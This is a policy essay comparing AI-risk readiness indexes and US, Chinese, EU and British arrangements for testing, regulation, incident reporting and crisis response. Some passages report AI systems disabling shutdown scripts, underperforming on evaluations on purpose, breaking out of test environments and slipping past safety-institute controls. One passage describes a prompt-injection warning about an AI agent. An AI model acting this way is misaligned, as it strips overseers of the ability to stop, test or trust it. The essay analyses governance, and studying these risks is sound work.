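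Four Beijing institutions contributed to the index, including the Center for Long-term AI and a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team is led by Zeng Yi, who warned the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The index grades the Chinese government, which Zeng advises as a board member of the national committee on AI governance. The team's funding also came from the state, through a national science programme and Beijing's city government.

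China came first and the United States second, both with more than 60 points out of 100. The first edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), covered 14 countries and ranked the United States first with 72.3 points and China second with 68.5. Germany scored 62.6, Britain 61.4 and France 55.3.

Zeng and colleagues explain the swap mainly by the repeal of a 2023 American executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which lowered the American score for legislation. This can't be the whole explanation. Under the 2025 rules, comprehensive AI law is one of three indicators in one of seven dimensions in one of four pillars, so its share of the total is:

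1/3 × 1/7 × 1/4 = 1/84, or about 1.2%

Even a fall from full marks to zero would cost only 1.2 points, and the United States had led by 3.8. The rules also name the United States as an example of a country that gets full marks on this indicator. Other changes must have contributed, such as the new indicators, the newer data or the 26 extra countries. For many of its indicators, AGILE measures each country's distance from the average instead of from the minimum:

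scaled score = 25 × (x − average) / spread + 50

An average country scores 50, and the makers limit scores to between 0 and 100. Because the formula uses the average and the spread across countries, adding countries changes every country's score.

The weights produce odd results elsewhere too. The number of reported AI incidents is the only indicator in its dimension, so it determines 12.5% of the total score, more than AI legislation, governing bodies and impact assessments combined (10.7%). Fewer reports mean a higher score, so a country where companies keep failures quiet would do better than one where journalists and courts expose them. This probably lowers the score of the United States, which accounted for 27% of the incidents recorded worldwide in 2024.

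Favourable attitudes to AI determine another 5%, compared with 3.6% for all AI legislation. The makers took most of the data on these attitudes from the 2024 Ipsos poll, including responses to the statements about excitement and about benefits and drawbacks. The Chinese public's enthusiasm therefore counts as evidence of effective governance, and so does any habit of agreeing with survey statements. In the 2024 edition, China got 82 points for effectiveness, more than any other country. The makers argue that public trust lays the groundwork for the healthy development of AI. But effective governance might make people more aware of AI's faults, and so less trusting.

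A more basic problem is that AGILE adds its pillars for governance and AI development together, though its guiding principle is that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development. A country with powerful AI and weak rules should then do badly, but it gets extra points for the powerful AI. Zeng and colleagues partly correct this by also sorting countries by their mix of scores, classing Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, for instance, as countries whose governance lags behind their AI. This classification fits the principle better than the ranking.

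### The Global Index for AI Safety

The same group published a companion index in February 2025 that deals with safety alone. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Index for AI Safety*, scored the same 40 countries on 12 dimensions in six pillars:

- **Governance environment:** cybersecurity and the number of AI safety incidents.
- **National institutions:** whether the country has an AI safety institute, network or laboratory.
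- **Governance instruments:** laws related to AI safety, and technical or policy frameworks.
- **Research status:** publications and patents on AI safety.
- **International participation:** involvement in ten declarations, summits and expert dialogues.
- **Existential Safety Preemption:** planning by governments and companies for risks to human survival.

The United States came first with 76.0 points, followed by Britain with 74.6 and China with 72.7. France scored 54.5 and Germany 49.4. This order is some evidence that the group does not simply favour China.

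The government's planning makes up 60% of a country's score on existential risk. No such plan was found in any of the 40 countries. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute gave six AI companies in 2024 for their strategies on existential safety. The American company Anthropic got the best grade, a D+. OpenAI got a D−, and both xAI and Meta failed. Google DeepMind's D counted for Britain, although the company is American-owned. Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company graded, failed.

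The most important finding in either of the Beijing indexes is probably that no government had a plan for the worst outcome, but the ranking doesn't show this. The United States scored 76 out of 100 for safety readiness without such a plan because, like the invented country with no safety staff, it made up the lost points elsewhere.

The index's list of laws shows how loosely it defines readiness. For the United States it counts S.754, a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats, and for China the general Cybersecurity Law. It credits France with no laws, although the European Union's AI Act had entered into force in August 2024. In AGILE, five months later, the same group gave EU members full marks for that act. For Argentina, the index counts as a safety institution a security unit that the government announced as a tool against cybercrime. Argentina ranks 13th, ahead of Italy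 and Switzerland. The index's makers acknowledge that most of the laws they found deal with cybersecurity and information security, and that few specifically address AI safety.

Newer attempts to measure preparation for AI's dangers are either narrower or, like the World Internet Conference's, not meant as rankings. Rost scored 31 countries and other jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or suffering. Britain came first with only 49 points out of 100. The index shows that countries can be ranked on their readiness for an event that has never happened, but Rost calls it preliminary and relied partly on language models for the scoring.

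### How much the indexes agree

The next table gives the ranks of five countries. A dash means that there is no exact figure here.

| Index | US | China | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 (195 countries) | 1 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Its resilience pillar alone | 9 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| AGILE Index 2024 (14 countries) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| AGILE Index 2025 (40 countries) | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
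| Global Index for AI Safety (40 countries) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

Smaller countries' ranks can differ much more between indexes. Denmark has the highest resilience score of all 195 countries in the Oxford index, but ranks 37th of 40 in the Global Index for AI Safety. Denmark had no AI safety institute and had taken part in none of the ten international initiatives counted in the safety index. Oxford's resilience score instead covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, as well as threats to security. Both results could be right, but either one alone would give a reader the wrong idea of Denmark.

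*Are We Ready for AI?* measures this kind of disagreement by correlating the indexes. The average correlation is 47% among five well-known indexes. It fell to 33% when Levy Yeyati added AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which focuses on human rights. At 33%, one index accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in another (0.33² = 0.11).

The averages combine pairs of indexes with very different correlations. The Oxford and IMF indexes have a correlation of 93%, so they rank countries similarly on readiness to adopt AI. AGILE has a correlation of 72% with the IMF index and 50% with Oxford's. The index on responsible AI has a negative correlation (−44%) with Stanford's ranking of AI research and industry, so countries with strong AI sectors tended to do worse on rights.

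China's ranks differed by 31 places across the seven indexes and India's by 61, compared with 12 for Britain and 4 for the United States. The American result therefore depends little on the choice of index, at least as a judgement of overall strength in AI. China's depends on whether an index emphasises research and industry, where it ranks second, or institutional quality and openness. Judging countries on values can also change the result greatly. A 2020 comparison of how responsibly 34 countries used AI put the United States 24th and China last, according to Biometric Update's *National ambitions dodgy AI policy and deployment*.

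The indexes are designed to measure different things, so low agreement doesn't prove that they are bad. One of the five well-known indexes, from the OECD, covers digital technology in general. AGILE also leaves out most of the poorest countries, which tends to weaken correlations because the remaining countries are more alike. But Levy Yeyati found an average correlation of only 58% even between the parts of six indexes that are all meant to measure research and innovation, so some of the disagreement comes from data and method.

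Two indexes can agree closely partly because richer countries tend to score higher on both, so agreement doesn't prove that the indexes are right. Income and whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean together explain 39% of the variation in Oxford scores and 43% in IMF scores.

### Counting documents

Many indicators record whether a document or an institution exists, because anyone can check that from abroad. AGILE gives a country 100 points for having a national AI strategy and 0 for not having one. All 40 countries had one, so the indicator doesn't distinguish between them. Other indicators cover whether the strategy includes concrete targets or measures, training and ethics, but not whether anyone carried them out. Iida and colleagues say that Jamaica, which rose from 122nd to 99th, strengthened its readiness by publishing an AI strategy. They give Egypt and Serbia 100 for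 policy capacity and Switzerland 39, which is hard to believe as a comparison of what these governments can do.

France has the world's third-highest Oxford score for public sector adoption, yet it came last in a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Public First ran the survey for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, with sponsorship from Google, which has an interest in persuading governments to use more AI. Nearly 45% of French public servants said they never use AI at work, according to The News International's *Which countries are worst and best in public sector AI race?*. Oxford's score includes digital services of every kind, which may partly explain why France's two results differ. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* reports that the survey also classed Germany as a cautious adopter and the United States and Britain as uneven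 ones. The survey did not cover China.

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* uses a questionnaire to score how well governments are prepared to use AI. This method leaves gaps when governments do not take part, which is why the 2025 edition has no results for the United States or Germany.

### Old data and incentives to look good

Rankings take months to compile, and AI policy changes in the meantime. AGILE 2025 uses data up to March 2025. The Global Index for AI Safety credits the United States with its AI Safety Institute, which the government has since turned into CAISI. In late October 2026, Oxford Insights still listed its 2025 edition as the latest. None of these indexes reflects the June 2026 American executive order on disclosing models or the October 2026 Chinese guidelines on risk warning and emergency response.

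Governments also have reasons to try to raise their scores. Ukraine's digital ministry announced the country's rise in the Oxford index under the headline *+14 spots in a year* (2025) and presented it as a sign of progress towards global leadership in technology. Saudi Arabia made ranking among the world's top 15 countries in AI an official goal, according to *Are We Ready for AI?*. It now ranks 15th in the Oxford index. That rank may reflect real progress and not just an effort to raise its score, since Saudi Arabia has invested heavily in AI and its public servants reported the most AI use in the Public First survey.

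Levy Yeyati reports that several Latin American governments published AI strategies, often in English, to become more visible in the rankings, even when they had almost no budget to carry them out. He calls this evidence anecdotal. He proposes an index with a common core and optional parts that each country chooses to suit its priorities. This would reduce the pressure to copy richer countries, but a government could also choose the parts in which it does well.

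The index makers accept some of these criticisms. Iida and colleagues count voluntary programmes as well as laws because they see many paths to readiness. They plan to refine their method and invite governments to send evidence for the next edition. That could fill gaps in the data, but it favours governments with staff to spare, and Oxford Insights is also paid to advise governments. Zeng and colleagues combine several data sources where they can, to reduce the effect of an error in any one of them. They present both of their indexes as tools for countries to find their own gaps. The *Global Index for AI Safety* says it does not aim to label countries as models or laggards, but it still lists their scores in order.

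### What an index misses in an emergency

No index measures how long a government would take to notice that separate failures have one cause. Noticing this would be the first step in responding if an AI system began attacking hospitals and power companies and copying itself to new computers faster than engineers could shut it down. The closest indicator is the number of reported incidents. A higher number lowers a country's score, although a steady flow of reports may mean that its warning system works.

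Someone must then have the power to order companies to disconnect their systems, and use it within hours. An index that counts institutions gives a safety institute the same credit whether it can issue such an order or only publish advice. The indexes also don't record whether officials have ever rehearsed the decision, whether they can reach the right engineers at night, or whether two agencies would both claim to be in charge.

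Adding up scores is particularly misleading here because the abilities that matter in an emergency can't make up for one another. Skilled investigators are of little use if nobody has the authority to act on their findings. It might be better to judge a country by its weakest necessary ability. Arvania would then score 0.30 and Belmora 0.40, whatever the weights. Even this would work only if the indicators measured the right abilities. The number of staff, for example, doesn't measure their skill or authority.

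National scores also treat each country as if it faced AI risks alone. Most countries depend on models and cloud services from the United States or China, so Denmark's safety might depend on whether an American company responds when the Danish government calls. If an AI system from the United States or China caused harm in the other country, the outcome could depend on whether the two governments believed each other's account of the incident. A country's score can include its signature on a joint declaration, but not whether a rival government would trust that country.

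Some indicators might even raise the scores of countries that are less prepared. AGILE gives higher scores to countries whose people trust AI, but people who trust AI tools may not check the tools' work, and about half of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that they don't. If an emergency began with an AI system giving false information, a less trusting public might notice sooner.

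## What governments have put in place

The Chinese government can block the public release of a new AI service, a power the US federal government generally lacks. But China's compulsory checks are mainly for forbidden content and social harm. American officials test models for more extreme dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but only if the developer agrees. Neither country has a national law requiring developers to show that a model is safe from catastrophic risks before releasing it. The two governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but by mid-November 2026 they had not said publicly how the warnings would work.

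In the table, "binding" means a company breaks the law if it refuses, and "voluntary" means it may refuse. "On paper" means a government has announced an arrangement but given the public little evidence that it works.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Binding tests of public services, mainly for political and social harm; voluntary tests for other dangers |
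| Rules for developers | Binding in some states; no comprehensive federal law | Binding for public services; mostly guidance on frontier risks |
| Reporting serious incidents | Binding in California; no comprehensive federal duty to tell the public | Binding duty to tell the authorities about cybersecurity incidents; no duty to tell the public |
| Emergency plans | Voluntary sharing of information on software flaws; other plans on paper | National plan and AI guidelines on paper, with little on frontier risks |
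| Decisions in a crisis | Authority divided among agencies below the president | Authority divided among agencies below the party leadership |
| Warning the other country | On paper | On paper |

### Testing frontier models

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, runs voluntary tests on models before their release, focusing on risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Biden administration set up this process to match the AI safety institutes that other governments were creating.

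Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, runs classified benchmarks (standard tests with secret contents) that help determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers that take part then give the government access to these models during a review period before release. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, but it also prevents outside experts from judging whether the government has set the right threshold.

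No company has to take part. The order rules out mandatory licensing and preclearance, and officials reportedly edited it in response to industry concerns, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that companies can choose when and how to engage with the review, but could face criticism if they decline and a model later harms national security. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that taking part may become an industry norm. This pressure probably works best on large companies that want a good relationship with the government. It would do little to stop a developer from declining if it expected its model to fail.

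China's most powerful check is the registration of AI services. Kyle Chan explains in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that most new models for public use must be registered with the government and pass a series of tests before release. Chinese officials worry about models that produce deepfakes of political leaders, depart from the official position on Taiwan, make users psychologically dependent or endanger children. Some of these are real everyday harms, but a model that avoids all of them could still help someone design a pathogen.

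CnAISDA does not fill this gap because it leaves testing to its members. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions of AI, and that it also advised the government. Making it a network meant the government did not have to choose one institution over its rivals. It also gave a formal platform to well-connected people such as Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. CnAISDA's leaders have credibly claimed government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship with the government.

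State-backed institutions do more of the testing. CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, has invited companies to sign up for its first batch of 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT's tests can find weaknesses that registration misses, as its 2025 tests of coding models did. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part, as it can in the United States.

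The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The developers had published their own safety test results for that specific model in only 31 cases, and in just nine of those at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

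The 3.6% figure counts only published test results, and companies could have run other tests privately. It also gives a minor model from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026. More worryingly, the firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results on cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. There are no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, so American practice is probably better, but the audit can't show by how much.

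Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in July and also evaluates frontier models independently. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

Independent AI safety work is rare in China because it is hard to fund. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent groups have almost no money, even though the country has 539 billionaires. Charities must register, accept government supervision and work under Communist Party leadership. The state wants private donors to pay for education, health care and poverty relief, but not to create independent centres of political influence. As a result, the government has to lead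 on AI safety, and few outside organisations can check its work.

Both governments check models mainly just before public release. These checks may come too late if a model does damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke out of a test environment. A developer can also use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, and neither CAISI's agreements nor China's registration system clearly covers that period.

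### Rules for developers

The clearest binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage such risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require anyone to approve a model before release. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

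The US federal government has tried to weaken state regulation of AI without replacing it. One of Trump's earlier orders created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. The department has since intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also reports that a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have created a federal framework for AI and temporarily overridden some state laws.

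The effect on risk readiness depends on which state laws are lost. Colorado's law deals with an everyday harm, so losing it would barely affect preparations for a catastrophe. Losing California's law would remove one of the few legal duties on American developers to report a dangerous failure, unless Congress enacted a similar one.

China has more binding national rules, but they mostly govern how companies offer AI to users. Chan mentions extensive rules on labelling AI-generated content and limits on how humanlike chatbots can be. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that China has also banned AI partners for minors. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, refers to AI, but according to Concordia AI it adds no binding duties for AI developers.

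China's main official document on extreme risks is non-binding guidance. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued a new version each year since 2024 under the direction of the CAC, the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses these annual updates to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws.

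The sections on loss of control have become more concrete. In 2024, TC260 could not rule out future AI obtaining resources by itself, replicating, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

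TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour that had already occurred by September 2026. It covers models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse on tests when they recognised that they were being evaluated, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress may exceed what people can foresee and control.

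TC260 recommends grading risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. It also calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. But its first priority is still to promote innovation. Its list of AI safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software, which are a real problem for Chinese companies but a separate one from how to stop a dangerous model.

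SemiAnalysis points out that the new framework creates no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities, so a developer can build a much more powerful model without automatically facing stricter rules. But some of the same ideas are moving closer to law. In May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

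A duty to "get better" is hard to enforce unless someone defines how good is good enough, which technical standards could do. China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes would be the first of its kind in the world. A separate report on standards proposes eight more for agents, with work on six to come in the next one or two years. The report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

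Chinese officials have also begun to warn about more kinds of misuse. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China warned about AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but Concordia AI found that the paper left out other AI-related weapons risks and cyberattacks. By September 2026, the internet regulator was warning about AI and biology as well as loss of control. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI affairs, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

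Companies in both countries have also made their own safety commitments. The commitments of 17 Chinese companies resemble those of Western developers, and Scott Singer called this "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against inferring too much from this similarity, because the party's political goals constrain companies and scientists. The lack of published tests is another reason to doubt the commitments.

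Even so, several Chinese developers have taken safety measures. Concordia AI reports that ByteDance has a new safety department, Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot has curbed the hacking abilities of its Kimi models. Such measures can reduce risk sooner than a national standard that is still in draft, but the companies could reverse them just as quickly.

### Emergency response

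Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities under measures issued in 2025, but they don't have to inform the public. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that no comprehensive federal rule guarantees public disclosure in the United States either. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents anyway. Colville found that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policies to protect whistleblowers.

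The Chinese reporting rule could still make China's government better informed than the US government. Officials can receive confidential reports, so they may know about incidents that haven't been made public. But the rule covers cybersecurity incidents, and a model that deceives its testers without breaking into anything might not count as one. The developer also might not recognise the behaviour as serious.

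China's national emergency plan includes AI, and separate guidelines set out how to respond to AI incidents. Concordia AI finds that the guidelines barely cover frontier risks. They are probably more useful to a company whose chatbot has leaked data than to officials trying to stop an AI system from copying itself between data centres.

China also has working channels for warnings about less extreme risks. In March 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the AI agent OpenClaw into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a light-hearted guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which got more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. This shows that Chinese security agencies can reach a large audience quickly, but not that they could shut down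 an agent already attacking other computers.

American preparations concentrate on cybersecurity. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended adding AI to the government's playbooks for cyber incidents. The June 2026 order provides for a clearinghouse where companies and the government can coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. Operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The order left officials to settle many of the details, with deadlines of 30 to 60 days for most tasks.

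A clearinghouse like this could help hospitals fix a weakness before an AI system exploits it. It would help much less once an attack was under way or if the danger did not involve software flaws. China's government dictates how companies disclose vulnerabilities, and Z.AI has removed a public list of flaws that its model had found. Z.AI now plans to publish new findings through state databases, so the authorities may get the information promptly while outside engineers have to wait.

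Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a problem for any plan that depends on switching a model off. A government can order a company to close a chatbot, but it can't recall copies that people have already saved in other countries. This matters especially for China because about 70% of modified models on the sharing platform Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. China introduced new AI export controls in October 2026, but Concordia AI does not expect them to end open-weight releases.

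### Who decides in a crisis

According to the Asia Society, a government can act on a warning about AI only if its agencies can evaluate models, define how much danger is too much, reconcile economic and security interests, and authorise a response. Without all four abilities, even an agreement between presidents creates "a channel rather than a process". Officials may be able to pass on a message that no one can do much about.

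Suppose China warns the United States that a Chinese AI agent has escaped and is entering American power companies' networks. CAISI has experts who could study the model, and the NSA would know more about the attack, but neither CAISI nor the new intelligence task force can order a company to act. The White House might have to decide, weighing the danger of waiting against the harm of disconnecting important services.

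A warning to China would run into similar problems, because the CAC, the Ministry of State Security and the industry ministry could each claim a role. CnAISDA knows foreign experts well but has no clear power to give orders. The party leadership can overrule all these bodies, so China has a clearer final authority than the United States. But leaders need accurate information from these agencies, which may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure.

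American arrangements are also less stable. The Asia Society points out that many senior officials are replaced every four years, possibly including those who know how to work with their Chinese counterparts. China has more continuity, but a participant in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that, at least until the spring of 2026, its leaders had put AI safety on their agenda without deciding what they wanted.

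Zhou Hui proposes a law that would let the State Council suspend dangerous AI systems. This would settle who may act, but not when they should do so. A clear threshold also matters because delay gives a fast-moving system more time to spread, while a shutdown based on a false alarm could itself do serious damage.

### Talks between the two countries

The first official American–Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations.

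Trump and Xi revived the idea of a China-US dialogue on AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) gives the views of several Chinese specialists at the time. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. She also worried about cyber and biological weapons spreading to non-state groups. Both risks are good reasons for rivals to talk, even if neither trusts the other's intentions.

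China and the US held their first session of talks on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. This gave the talks a regular place in the relationship between the two governments, but it also made trade officials, who don't test AI models, partly responsible for them. It also tied the talks to trade disputes, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

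Days later, Xi visited Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. It also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They did not agree to slow development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China's position was the same.

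On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would lead the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

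A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, which incidents would lead to an alert or what either side would do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments may have good reasons to keep some of these details secret. But if officials have not privately agreed on a threshold for alerts, one side could treat a serious escape as an internal company matter while the other expected an immediate call.

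Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China opposed the new rules. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This appears to go further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button after a computer has chosen it. Each country would also find it hard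 to check what the other's military does.

The agreements reached by early December could still reduce the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding. A short message saying that an attack came from a runaway agent might persuade the other government to wait before it retaliates. The two governments could make these messages more believable by exchanging test methods and practising with invented incidents. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

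### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone further than the United States or China in passing binding law to address concerns about frontier models. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine providers that break these rules. The duties depend partly on how powerful a model is, a link that SemiAnalysis found missing in China.

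An obligation to report an incident doesn't specify how the EU's 27 governments should respond. If a foreign AI system disrupted several countries' electricity networks at once, governments would need to share evidence and agree quickly on which services to disconnect. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, two research organisations, have called for a European preparedness plan for advanced AI. Such a plan would add to the AI Act, which deals mainly with how companies behave before and after they release AI systems.

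Britain has concentrated on technical expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests Chinese as well as American models, and in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls on one of the institute's test environments. The institute can find dangerous behaviour but has no general power to ban a model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is also to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could bring test results to ministers who have the authority to act. That could address the problem the Asia Society sees in Washington and Beijing, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

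### Does central authority make China better prepared?

The strongest argument for China's system is that it can act quickly. The government can impose a rule nationwide without first fighting dozens of regional governments in court. It already requires registration for public AI services and can demand incident reports from companies. Its guidance on loss of control has gone through three versions in three years, and a mandatory standard for agents is on the way. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that people who think Beijing dismisses AI risk overlook how much regulation it is planning.

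The same powers can make problems harder to discover. Schaefer expects that China would keep the details of a major security incident secret, as she thinks it did with COVID-19. Colville fears similar secrecy. Independent organisations in China have little money to investigate, and an engineer who finds something embarrassing has few safe ways to make it public. In the United States, companies can also hide failures, but journalists, courts and independent researchers have more freedom to expose them.

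The two arguments concern different stages of an emergency, so neither settles how the two systems would perform. Central authority helps once leaders know what is wrong and want to act, while openness helps more when the first signs are scattered among companies or officials have reasons to play them down. China's existing rules also suggest that a lack of power is not its main limitation. The government already requires tests for political content and could require them for biological weapons or loss of control, but so far it has given priority to political content.

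Open-weight models make secrecy more dangerous for other countries. Schaefer thinks a major incident could lead Beijing to restrict their release, and Beijing could probably do so quickly. That might prevent the next dangerous model from spreading, but people abroad would still be running the old one and would need to know what had gone wrong with it.

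## How governments reacted to job fears and AI incidents

China's government has twice stopped issuing permits for driverless taxis, first because drivers feared for their jobs and later because more than 100 of the cars broke down at once. Chinese courts and labour officials have also told companies that they can't dismiss people simply because AI can do the work. In the United States, the firmest reactions came from states and cities. California sued OpenAI over a break-in by its AI agents, and a city in Arizona rejected a data centre. Unlike plans and readiness scores, these cases show how governments behave under pressure, but they are few and none was a catastrophe.

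### Driverless taxis and delivery robots

The Chinese technology company Baidu launched its driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, in August 2022. By July 2024 it had more than 500 cars in Wuhan, a city of over 13 million people, and taxi drivers were petitioning the transport authority to limit them, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers as service gains popularity* (2024). In late June, a Wuhan taxi company had published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a Chinese expression for taking away their livelihood. Sheehan notes that the letter was more about ride-hailing apps than driverless cars, but the part about the cars spread. A couple of weeks later, one of the driverless cars hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the talk of stolen rice bowls became a top trending topic.

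The drivers were already struggling. Reuters' *China’s drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers* (2024) quoted one of them, Liu Yi, who had started driving part-time because construction work had slowed and who predicted that "everyone will go hungry". The industry ministry declined to comment to Reuters. But in the second half of 2024 the authorities froze Baidu's approvals for new vehicles and its expansion into more cities for several months, according to Scanlon (2026) in *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions*. Permits resumed in early 2025, so the freeze protected drivers only temporarily.

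A permit freeze seems a large response to a letter and a minor accident. In another account Sheehan heard, taxi drivers paralysed the service with a kind of strike, repeatedly hailing the driverless cars and cancelling at the last minute. That would better explain the freeze, because the Communist Party pays close attention to collective action. But Sheehan found no trace of a strike online and can't tell whether the story was a rumour or censors removed the evidence.

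Regulators imposed the second freeze faster than the first. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers and disrupting traffic. In April, three agencies met with officials from cities that had driverless taxis or trials, and regulators suspended new licences, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Baidu also had to suspend its Wuhan service during the investigation. According to the same article, regulators imposed the 2024 freeze to calm public sentiment. In 2026 they were mainly reacting to a technical failure, though the public was still uneasy about jobs.

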